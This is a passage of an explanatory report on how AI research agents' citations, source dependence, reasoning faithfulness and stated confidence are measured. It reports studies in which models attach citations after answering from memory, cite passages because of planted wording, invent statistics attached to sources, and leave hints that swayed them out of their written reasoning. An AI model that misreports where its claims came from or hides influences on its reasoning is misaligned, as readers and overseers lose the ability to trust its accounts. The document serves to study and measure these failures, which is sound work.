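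Suppose a report has ten claims and twelve citations. Six claims are fully supported. Three of these have one citation each, and the other three each have two that support the claim only in combination, which makes nine relevant citations. Of the remaining four claims, three each cite one page that doesn't support them, and one has no citation. Recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and precision is 9/12, or 0.75.

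ALCE handles joint support well. It counts both citations for the claim about the server's clock, because removing either one would leave the claim unsupported. Readers need both the precision and recall scores, since an agent can improve one at the expense of the other. An agent that cites only its safest claim can have perfect precision but very low recall, while one that attaches every page it read to every sentence may have high recall but will have poor precision.

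Other studies use the same terms, or similar scores, differently. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) compares an agent's citations with those in a real article, so a citation can count as correct without supporting its sentence. Onweller and colleagues report the share of claim–citation pairs in which the source supports the claim. A passage with no citations doesn't lower this score, but a claim that needs two sources together can count as two failures.

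### What tests of research agents have found

Deep-research agents search the web many times and then write long reports with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in this role, with questions from a pool of 130. For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of cited pages were relevant. The cited page supported the claim less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report at all. All of these models now have successors, so the gap between relevance and support may be more informative than the exact percentages. Some models probably answered fewer than 130 questions, because one model's success rate is 83.3%, which isn't possible with 130.

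In a second test, the team limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations with support | Claude Opus 4.6: citations with support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every setting, over 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only opened the links would not have noticed a problem. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models had too much information to combine accurately. Another possibility is that agents make more specific claims after more searching, and specific claims are harder to support.

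Giving a model more text from each source may improve support, even if giving it more sources does not. Chaganti had a small model with 4 billion parameters write research briefs on a laptop for 63 tasks. When the model saw 400 characters of each retrieved paper, the cited paper supported 45% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, support rose to 58%, and a second automatic judge confirmed this gain. Support was also 58% when Chaganti supplied the papers that the real authors had cited, so at 1,500 characters search quality made no difference to support, though it did affect whether the briefs cited the right papers.

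Earlier tests gave higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The difference could come from the questions, the systems, the method of matching citations to sentences or the judge, so figures from separate studies are hard to compare.

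A score for the finished report also doesn't show where its errors began. A deep-research system often consists of several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with its own input and look for four kinds of error:

- The input doesn't support the statement (a hallucination).
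- The statement relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some citations but left out others that the statement needs.

For each faulty sentence in the final report, the researchers test the agent that wrote it. If that agent's work is sound, they follow the supporting passages back to the previous agent, and continue until they find an error or reach a web page. They ran three leading open-source systems on 20 tasks.

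| System | Citation recall | Agents where errors in the report began | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, chapter writer 47.4% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that didn't contain them.

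AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences and its orchestrator in only 31%, yet the orchestrator was blamed for most of the errors in the final report. One reason is that some of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The method for assigning errors also overstates the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first faulty agent. If the orchestrator mishandles a citation, the error is assigned to the orchestrator even when the researcher's note was also wrong.

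Short extracts from single pages were the most reliable material in AI-Q, and 3.8% of them contained mistakes. Summaries that combined several pages had mistakes in 62% of sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate trial, they kept the notes but told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Over 50 questions, each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so part of that gain may be due to chance. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

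SourceCheckup (2025) tested whether the sources cited by language models support the models' medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup found that a working link did not ensure that the source fully supported the statement, even when the model retrieved documents before answering.

### How far automatic judges agree with people

In the tests of research agents, models judged whether a source supported a claim, so any errors in their judgments affect the results. Raw agreement with people can make such a judge look better than it is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic pipeline to check whether references existed, and the pipeline agreed with a human check on 96% of 50 citations. But 88% of the citations were real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%.

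Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The always-"real" rule would score 0, because its 88% agreement is exactly the amount expected by chance.

Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 of AI-Q's sentences by type of error. Agreement between pairs of annotators was κ = 0.71 before a third person settled their differences. The automatic method matched the final labels on 76% of sentences (κ = 0.62). Agreement between the method and people seems a little lower than agreement among people, though 50 sentences are too few to measure the difference well.

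Leung and colleagues compared eight models as judges on 624 claim–citation pairs from one long report covering subjects from black holes to sourdough. They altered about 60% of the claims, for instance by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models proposed labels, and a human reviewer confirmed or corrected them all. The judges' agreement with these labels on whether the source supported the claim ranged from κ = 0.58 to 0.70. The differences between judges were within the margin of error, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Two of the judges had also helped propose the labels, which may have raised their scores.

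The judges erred mainly by being too strict. They rejected about 86% of even the subtlest alterations, but each also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. A judge this strict makes an agent look worse than it is. Suppose 75% of an agent's citations are good, and a judge rejects 30% of the good ones and accepts 5% of the bad. It will report a score of 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 54%. This may explain some of the low scores that Onweller and colleagues reported, since Leung and colleagues built on the same checking system. But error rates from a single report full of planted mistakes are too uncertain to correct those scores.

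A judge's bias also matters when developers use the judge to train agents. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give citation quality a fifth of the weight in the score that trains their agent. Leung and colleagues warn that an overly strict judge could teach an agent to hedge or cite less, while a lenient one could reward bad citations.

The six models that proposed labels disagreed about support in 115 of the 624 pairs. On those pairs, individual models matched the human's final label only 43% to 67% of the time, so running two or three cheap judges and sending their disagreements to a person may be a better use of money than running one expensive judge.

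## Dependence: whether the named source shaped the claim

Dependence concerns how the agent came to write the claim, which a support check ignores. An output depends on a source if removing the source or changing its content would have changed the output. No log can record this directly, so Wang and colleagues always class dependence as an inferred link.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls sources that support a statement "corroborative" and sources that caused the model to write it "contributive". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. If a model answers from memory and then finds a source to match, the paper calls the result post-rationalisation.

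### Two agents, one sentence

Suppose two agents both write "The library returns timestamps in UTC" and link to the same page, which states exactly that. Agent A opened the page and took the fact from it. Agent B recalled the fact from training, wrote the sentence and then looked for a page that agreed.

The difference matters when the page turns out to be wrong or malicious. If the library's developers retract the page because it was wrong, readers of both reports lose their evidence. Deleting the page from the agents' search index should stop A from repeating the error, but B will keep repeating it, perhaps with a link to another page. If an attacker planted the page, A's sentence shows that the attack worked, whereas B would have written the same sentence without it. An investigator should therefore look for other things A did because of the attack.

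Knowing whether a claim depended on its source also helps predict other outputs. If the next version of the library switches to local time and its documentation is updated, A will probably report the change, but B may still write "UTC" and cite a page that now contradicts it.

### Is support enough for a reader?

One could argue that a reader who has checked that the cited page is reliable and supports the claim does not also need to check dependence. The reader opens a citation to decide whether to believe the claim, and how the agent came to write the sentence should not affect that decision, just as a proof is valid however the mathematician found it.

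This seems mostly right for a single claim and a reader who opens the page. Accurate documentation is good evidence for UTC whichever agent cites it, so Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go too far when they argue, in *Cited but Unused*, that a page does not help confirm a claim it agrees with but did not produce.

The comparison with a proof is the weak point. A proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, but a citation points to one page out of many. If B looks only for a page that agrees, it may pass over five that disagree, and the reader will not know. Many readers also never open the link. They take the citation as a sign that the agent looked the fact up, and so believe that the claim depends on the source.

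Developers have a different reason to test for dependence, which is to fix errors. If the agent's wrong claim came from a page, they can correct or remove the page, but that won't help if the claim came from the model's memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add the case of a model that misreads a page. A support check may find no source for the resulting claim, but a dependence test should find the sentence the model misread.

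### Removing or altering a source

The simplest test is to remove a source, run the model again and check whether it still makes the claim. A tester can also leave the source in place and change the fact in it. These two tests can disagree, as the invented example below shows. A model receives the library's documentation and a forum answer, both of which give UTC, and the table shows how likely the model is to answer "UTC".

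| What the model receives | Does not know the fact | Knows it but follows the pages | Knows it and ignores the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pages | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Documentation only | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Forum answer only | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Neither page | 20% | 96% | 96% |
| Both pages, altered to give local time | 3% | 10% | 95% |

The model that does not know the fact relies on the pages, but removing one page at a time would not reveal this, because the remaining page still supplies the fact. For the model that knows the fact but follows the pages, removing both pages has almost no effect, while altering both changes the answer. A record of dependence should therefore state which change the tester made. Only the model in the last column behaves like agent B.

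Abbas and colleagues ran the alteration test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers picked a value, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their answers from the passages.

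One model, Qwen2.5-7B, was also asked the questions without any passages. It could produce the original value for 220 of 425 claims, but when given the altered passages, it had followed them for 191 of those 220. So a model will often answer from the passages it is given even when it already knows the fact.

The measured rate depends on the size of the change. For the same model, answers from memory made up 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years, presumably because a model is more likely to reject an absurd date. The rate also depends on small details of the method. The team at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates. Stronger models may also notice the test. The 14-billion-parameter model gave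 both values and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases.

Abbas and colleagues found that automatic entailment checks could not identify which answers came from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they wrote. That can't be the whole explanation in this experiment, because the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, and a good checker should have detected that. In ordinary use, though, the page and the model's memory usually agree, so even a perfect support check would pass both the agent that used the page and the one that answered from memory.

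### Fitting a simple model to many removals

Removing one source at a time misses redundant sources, and trying every combination soon becomes impossible. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, samples the combinations instead:

1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random half or so of them and calculate how likely the model would be to write its original statement.
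3. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this likelihood from which sources were present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
5. Use each source's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The method needs so few because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences.

For the model that doesn't know the fact in the table, the average likelihood of "UTC" is 94.5% across the two cases with the documentation and 57% across the two without it. The documentation therefore gets a weight of 37.5 percentage points, and so does the forum answer. Neither got credit when the tester removed them one at a time. But the linear model is inaccurate here because it treats the effects as additive. It predicts 38% with neither page, when the true figure is 20%, and an impossible 113% with both. ContextCite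 works with log-odds, which rules out impossible probabilities, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues still expect it to be less reliable when many sources repeat the same information.

ContextCite works well when a single source has a strong effect. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the text, it ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It is much worse at detecting when a model answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite's scores could distinguish answers recalled from memory from answers drawn from the passages. The scores had an AUROC of 0.507, which means they ranked a random recalled answer as more likely to be recalled than a random passage-based answer 50.7% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. If a model already knows a fact, removing the passage may barely change its answer, even when the model followed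 the passage.

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

Indirect dependence is a bigger problem for agents. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source for the birth year may not change the age. Agents' final reports often depend on their own notes in the same way, so a tester who deletes a web page but leaves the notes will see little change. The tester could instead delete the page where the agent first read it and rerun everything after that. But the agent may then search for different things, and any emails it sends or files it deletes will be real unless someone isolates the run.

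Reruns also vary by chance, since models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random. ContextCite avoids this by calculating the likelihood of the original wording, which requires access to the model's probabilities. Without that access, a tester has to count outcomes over repeated runs. Detecting a fall in an outcome's frequency from 95% to 80%, with the usual statistical thresholds, takes about 75 runs with the page and 75 without it. That is practical for a short answer but not for a coding task that takes hours.

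ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the calculations can run in parallel and one set covers every statement in the answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses less computation to approximate the effect of removing sources one at a time, for example by substituting a smaller model, but loses some accuracy.

### Reading the model's internal state

A model's attention weights control how much each earlier fragment of text contributes to the next one. Reading them takes little compute because the model doesn't have to be rerun. But a high weight doesn't show that the output would have changed without that text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention to estimate the effects of removing text, so the estimates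 still have to match the results of actual removal.

Abbas and colleagues had more success comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, which gave an average AUROC of 0.79 across the six models. But at most 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory, so most flags would have been false alarms. The comparison mainly detects whether the model had already learned the fact. Among facts it had learned, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B dropped to 0.65.

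### Facts from training

Removing a training document to test whether a claim depends on it would require retraining the model, which is rarely practical. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that instead searches for the model's wording in its training data. It works for the OLMo family of models, whose training data is public, but most developers keep their training data private.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The software splits the output into fragments and, from the start of each word, finds the longest stretch of text that also appears verbatim in the training data. It searches with a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the data, so it doesn't have to read trillions of fragments each time. It then adjusts the matches so they don't cut words in half, and discards any inside a longer match. In a short biography of Celine Dion, for example,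 one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The user sees each match and the documents that contain it, on average within 4.5 seconds.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, not that the model learned them from that document. The tool would probably find many tutorials with wording similar to the claim that Python's clock function returns local time. The model may have learned the fact from all of them, or from a page that put it differently, and removing any one page from the training data would probably change nothing. *OLMoTrace* claims only to show where a model "may have learned" to produce certain words.

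The tool can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Every new name breaks a match, so for snippets longer than 15 fragments the tool was much worse at finding the original than a method that compares sets of short fingerprints. Matching may also reveal little about the part of an output that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matched text in its reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decisions were probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the gap.

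### Citations that follow the wording

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations depend on a passage's meaning or merely its wording. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite sources. After the model had answered a question, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

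Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a comparison in which they planted nothing. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article was still there.

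Planting words in a retrieved but uncited passage moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. When the answer already cited the passage elsewhere, the model had cited all such passages before planting and, by a loose count, cited 79% to 90% of them afterward, so the later figure alone does not show that planting had an effect. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one dataset. All the models received fixed passages, so the result may not hold when the agents run their own searches.

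These figures don't measure how often the model answered from memory, because it may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong link. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions, since the doctored passage does contain the words.

Work on a model's internals makes it more plausible that answering and citing are separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed whether the model cited. Matching names between the document and the question was an early and important step. If "Uganda" appeared in both, the model became more likely to cite. The internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences.

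Amplifying the relevant components by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had missed and barely changed the accuracy of its answers. The model can therefore start citing without answering differently. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from simple questions about single facts, so larger models may cite differently.

### What reasoning text leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is often the fullest explanation in a trace. Researchers can test it by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions that influence.

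In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same six types of hint to 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which offer an opinion to agree with. Similarly, if a developer tells a coding agent "it's probably a time-zone thing", that remark may lead the agent to its diagnosis while its reasoning mentions only the code.

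A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognised. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a trace that stores only the answers will lose most of the acknowledgements.

The exact rates are uncertain because graders disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, barely better than chance.

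The hint test works only for influences that researchers plant. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a broader test, in which a second model reads the first model's explanation and predicts its answer to a changed question. An explanation that names the real influences should make those predictions more accurate. For the login bug, the second model might predict what the agent would have diagnosed if the server had been set to UTC.

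### Asking the model for its source

A user can also ask the model whether an answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* studied what determines the model's reply to this question, using four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and simple facts such as the capital of France. As a model processes text, it stores internal values for each fragment and uses them when it writes later ones. The researchers let the model answer, changed some of these stored values, and then asked for the source.

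Removing or replacing the document at that point never changed the reply, so the model was not rereading the document to work out where its answer came from. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored values for the question and answer from one run to the other. In every eligible case, the reply switched to match the run that supplied the values. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" when given an irrelevant document named that document as its source after the copying.

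The reply therefore depends on something left over from answering the question, so it is not just a plausible story made up afterwards. Shifting the stored values in the same direction while the model was answering could also change which source the answer came from. On two models, this moved 51% to 71% of answers from the document to memory, and 73% to 85% from memory to the document.

The replies may still be inaccurate. When a document said "Paris", the models named it as their source even though they already knew the answer. The stored values may record that a relevant document was available or that the model used it, and the experiments could not show which. The experiments also did not test natural searches, where several pages may agree with each other and with the model's memory.

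## Confidence: what the number refers to and how it is scored

A claim can be false even when it is based on a good source, so a reader also wants to know how likely it is to be right. Some records include a number for this, but the number alone gives the reader little information. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the maker of an AI coding tool, records which lines of code came from an AI model. Its sample record covers lines written by a Claude model in one file and by GPT-4o in another. The record ends with a free-form "metadata" section that contains the entry "confidence": 0.95.

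The specification never defines the confidence entry. It could be the probability that an AI wrote the lines, that the record names the right models, or that the code works. The format records authorship, and its designers list quality assessment as a non-goal, so the entry probably concerns who wrote the lines. Even then, 0.95 might apply to each file separately or to both together. If it applies to each file and the errors are independent, the chance that both attributions are right is about 90%. Another tool could also use the same name for a different quantity, and software that read both records could not distinguish the two.

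### The parts of a confidence statement

Besides the number, a confidence statement needs the event it is about, the information available at the time, the person or program that produced it, and a way to judge the outcome. The agent's statement that it is "90% confident that the bug is fixed" could become this record:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | For two weeks after release, every user who complained stays logged in for the full half hour |
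| Information | The old code, the library's documentation and 48 passing tests, but no attempt to reproduce the fault |
| Producer | The coding agent, its model version and the question that prompted the number |
| Judgement | The developer checks the site's session log after two weeks |

The evidence an agent had when it gave a confidence number matters because a good forecast changes as evidence arrives. Suppose an agent writes 100 fixes and 70 of them hold. Of the 80 that pass their tests, 68 hold, and of the 20 that fail, 2 hold. The agent could correctly give every fix a 70% chance of holding before the tests, then 85% to those that pass and 10% to those that fail. Someone who found 70% and 85% for the same fix in a record that omitted this evidence might think one was a mistake.

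Which system produced a confidence number matters because past accuracy is evidence only about that system. If the developer switches to a new model, or a separate checking program starts to supply the numbers, the old accuracy results may no longer apply.

The choice of which outcomes to check can also distort the results. If the developer investigates only the fixes that users complain about, nearly all the fixes with a known outcome will have failed, and even a well-calibrated agent will look overconfident. The developer should check every forecast or a random sample.

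### Four things called confidence

People use "confidence" for at least four different things, and a coding agent's report could contain all of them.

| Meaning | Example from the login fix | What someone could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a claim is true | 70% that the cause is a time-zone error | The real cause, once someone finds it |
| Probability that the task succeeded | 90% that users stay logged in | The session log |
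| Strength of the evidence | One file, one web page and 48 tests | A list of what the agent read and ran |
| Reliability of a source | The library's documentation is usually right | The source's past errors |

An agent can be 70% confident in its diagnosis and 90% confident in its fix, because a fix can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. With a single "confidence" field, the agent could record only one of these numbers.

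A source's reliability also differs from the probability that any one of its claims is true. NATO's rules for intelligence reports, reproduced in Dragos's *STANAG 2511*, require analysts to rate the two independently. A letter from A to F rates the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information. A report from a usually reliable source gets B2 if the information is probably true, and B6 if nobody can judge whether it is true. The top rating for information requires confirmation from a different source, so two agents repeating the same guess would not qualify.

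### Two coins at 50%

The strength of the evidence is the easiest of the four to confuse with a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the difference with two coins. One is known to be fair, and about half of its hundred recorded tosses came up heads. The other has an unknown bias and no recorded tosses. The natural forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins, but only the forecast for the first coin is based on evidence.

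New evidence changes the two forecasts by different amounts. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If one toss of the unknown coin lands heads, they should raise their forecast of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. For a coin that has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises the forecast only to about 50.5%.

Outcomes alone can't show whether a 50% forecast was made for a coin known to be fair or for one whose bias is unknown. Across a thousand coins with biases that lean equally in both directions, about half of the first tosses will land heads, so 50% is as well calibrated for them as for fair coins. But the difference should affect what a developer does next. More work may not help much if an agent gives a diagnosis 50% after ruling out most alternatives, but one quick test could settle the question if the agent gives 50% because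 it has read nothing.

Some philosophers represent belief about the unknown coin as a range from 0 to 1 instead of a single 0.5. The width of the range is not always a good measure of how little evidence there is. In an example from the encyclopedia, one reliable witness reports a bias towards heads and an equally reliable one reports a bias towards tails. There is then more evidence than before, but the range is still wide. For an agent's output, a list of the evidence is probably more useful than a second number, and the trace already contains most of that evidence.

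### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), requires intelligence analysts to separate likelihood from confidence. It divides likelihood into seven ranges with fixed names, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence is a judgement about the basis for the assessment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Under these rules, an analyst would give both coins a "roughly even chance" of landing heads, with high confidence for the fair coin and low confidence for the other.

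The rule has not worked as well as intended. A 2019 paper that the government released in 2024 (National Intelligence University, 2024) reports that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels. Agencies therefore used different criteria, and senior readers were confused about what the levels meant. The paper also argues that likelihood and confidence are distinct but not fully separable, since it would be nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement.

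The coins avoid this problem because their probability is 50%, which is also where a forecaster with no evidence is likely to start. A forecast near 0% or 100% normally needs strong evidence, so an agent that reports 98% with "weak evidence" has probably made a mistake. Software could flag that combination.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had a similar difficulty separating confidence from probability. IPCC (2007) said that its authors could have high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to land heads. But it also defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which turned confidence back into a probability. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) removed those odds and told authors to base confidence on the evidence and how well it agrees. They also ruled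 out using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors describe both and assign no confidence level. An agent's record could likewise allow "no basis for an estimate", and a developer could check claims marked that way first.

### Calibration and discrimination

We can score a probability once we have defined the event and recorded the outcome. Let c be the stated confidence in a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong.

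Calibration means that, for every p the agent states, a share p of the claims with c = p are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right claims higher scores than wrong ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent can be perfectly calibrated by scoring every claim at the agent's overall success rate, although this doesn't help anyone find the errors.

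Researchers mostly use three measures:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|. The N claims go into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin b, n_b is the number of claims, acc_b the share that are right and conf_b the average confidence. Zero is best.
- **Brier score** = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)². This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. Zero is best.
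- **AUROC** = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong). This is the chance that a random right claim outscores a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. One is best, and 0.5 is guessing.

Suppose an agent gives ten claims a confidence of 0.9 and another ten 0.6, and six in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first group and 0 for the second. Each group holds half the claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

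Under the Brier score, a right claim at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so the ten claims at 0.9 average 0.33. At 0.6, a right claim scores 0.16 and a wrong one scores 0.36, so those ten average 0.24. The average for all twenty claims is 0.285.

Pairing each of the 12 right claims with each of the 8 wrong ones gives 96 pairs. The right claim has the higher score in 24 pairs, the wrong one does in 24, and the other 48 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (24 + 48/2) / 96 = 0.5.

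The table compares this case with three others that also have 12 correct claims out of 20. The last column shows how many of the 8 errors a developer would find by checking the ten lowest-scoring claims.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9 (6 right), ten at 0.6 (6 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 | 4 |
| All twenty at 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 4 on average |
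| Ten at 0.9 (9 right), ten at 0.3 (3 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 7 |
| Ten at 0.99 (9 right), ten at 0.95 (3 right) | 0.37 | 0.365 | 0.81 | 7 |

Restating every score as 0.6 makes the first agent perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the developer choose what to check. The agent in the last row is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, yet its scores are as useful for finding errors as those in the third row. Choosing which claims to check therefore requires a high AUROC, and deciding whether a claim is safe enough to act on requires good calibration as well.

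The Brier score reflects both properties. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to split it into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy claims from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. That last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in all four cases. The first agent has a penalty of 0.045 and no credit, so its Brier score is 0.285. The third has no penalty and a credit of 0.09, so its score is 0.15.

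The third term makes Brier scores hard to compare across tasks of different difficulty. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that a Llama 3 model had its worst ECE on questions in Chinese, at 0.42, but nearly its best Brier score among the non-English languages, at 0.196. Most of its answers were wrong, and it gave them fairly low confidence. In a simpler case, an agent that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0.4 has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 of a perfectly calibrated agent that is right half the time and always states 0.5.

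### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

If an agent's scores affect how developers train it or whether they use it, the scoring rule should not reward false numbers. Suppose claims of a certain kind are right with probability q, and the agent states p for each. Its average Brier cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The number the agent states doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when p = q. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the agent states the true rate. If 35% of the claims are right, stating 0.73 gives an average penalty of 0.372, while stating 0.35 gives 0.2275. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

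Scores that look similar to the squared difference between confidence and outcome can fail to reward accurate confidence. Suppose 35% of a set of claims are true and the score uses the absolute difference instead. Stating 0.35 for every claim gives an average penalty of 0.455, while stating 0 gives only 0.35. An agent trained on that score would learn to exaggerate its certainty.

ECE is not a proper score either. If the agent in the third row of the table gave every claim 0.6 instead of 0.9 or 0.3, its ECE would still be 0, even though its confidence would no longer show which claims were more doubtful. Its Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.24. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can also produce a deceptively low ECE when most answers are right. For example, an agent that is right 95% of the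 time and always states 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.04, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

### Bins, sample size and favourite numbers

ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the claims. Suppose an agent makes ten claims with 0.9 confidence and six are right, then makes ten with 0.6 confidence and nine are right. If each group has its own bin, ECE is 0.30. If one bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE falls to 0, even though the scores are misleading because the agent's less confident claims are right more often.

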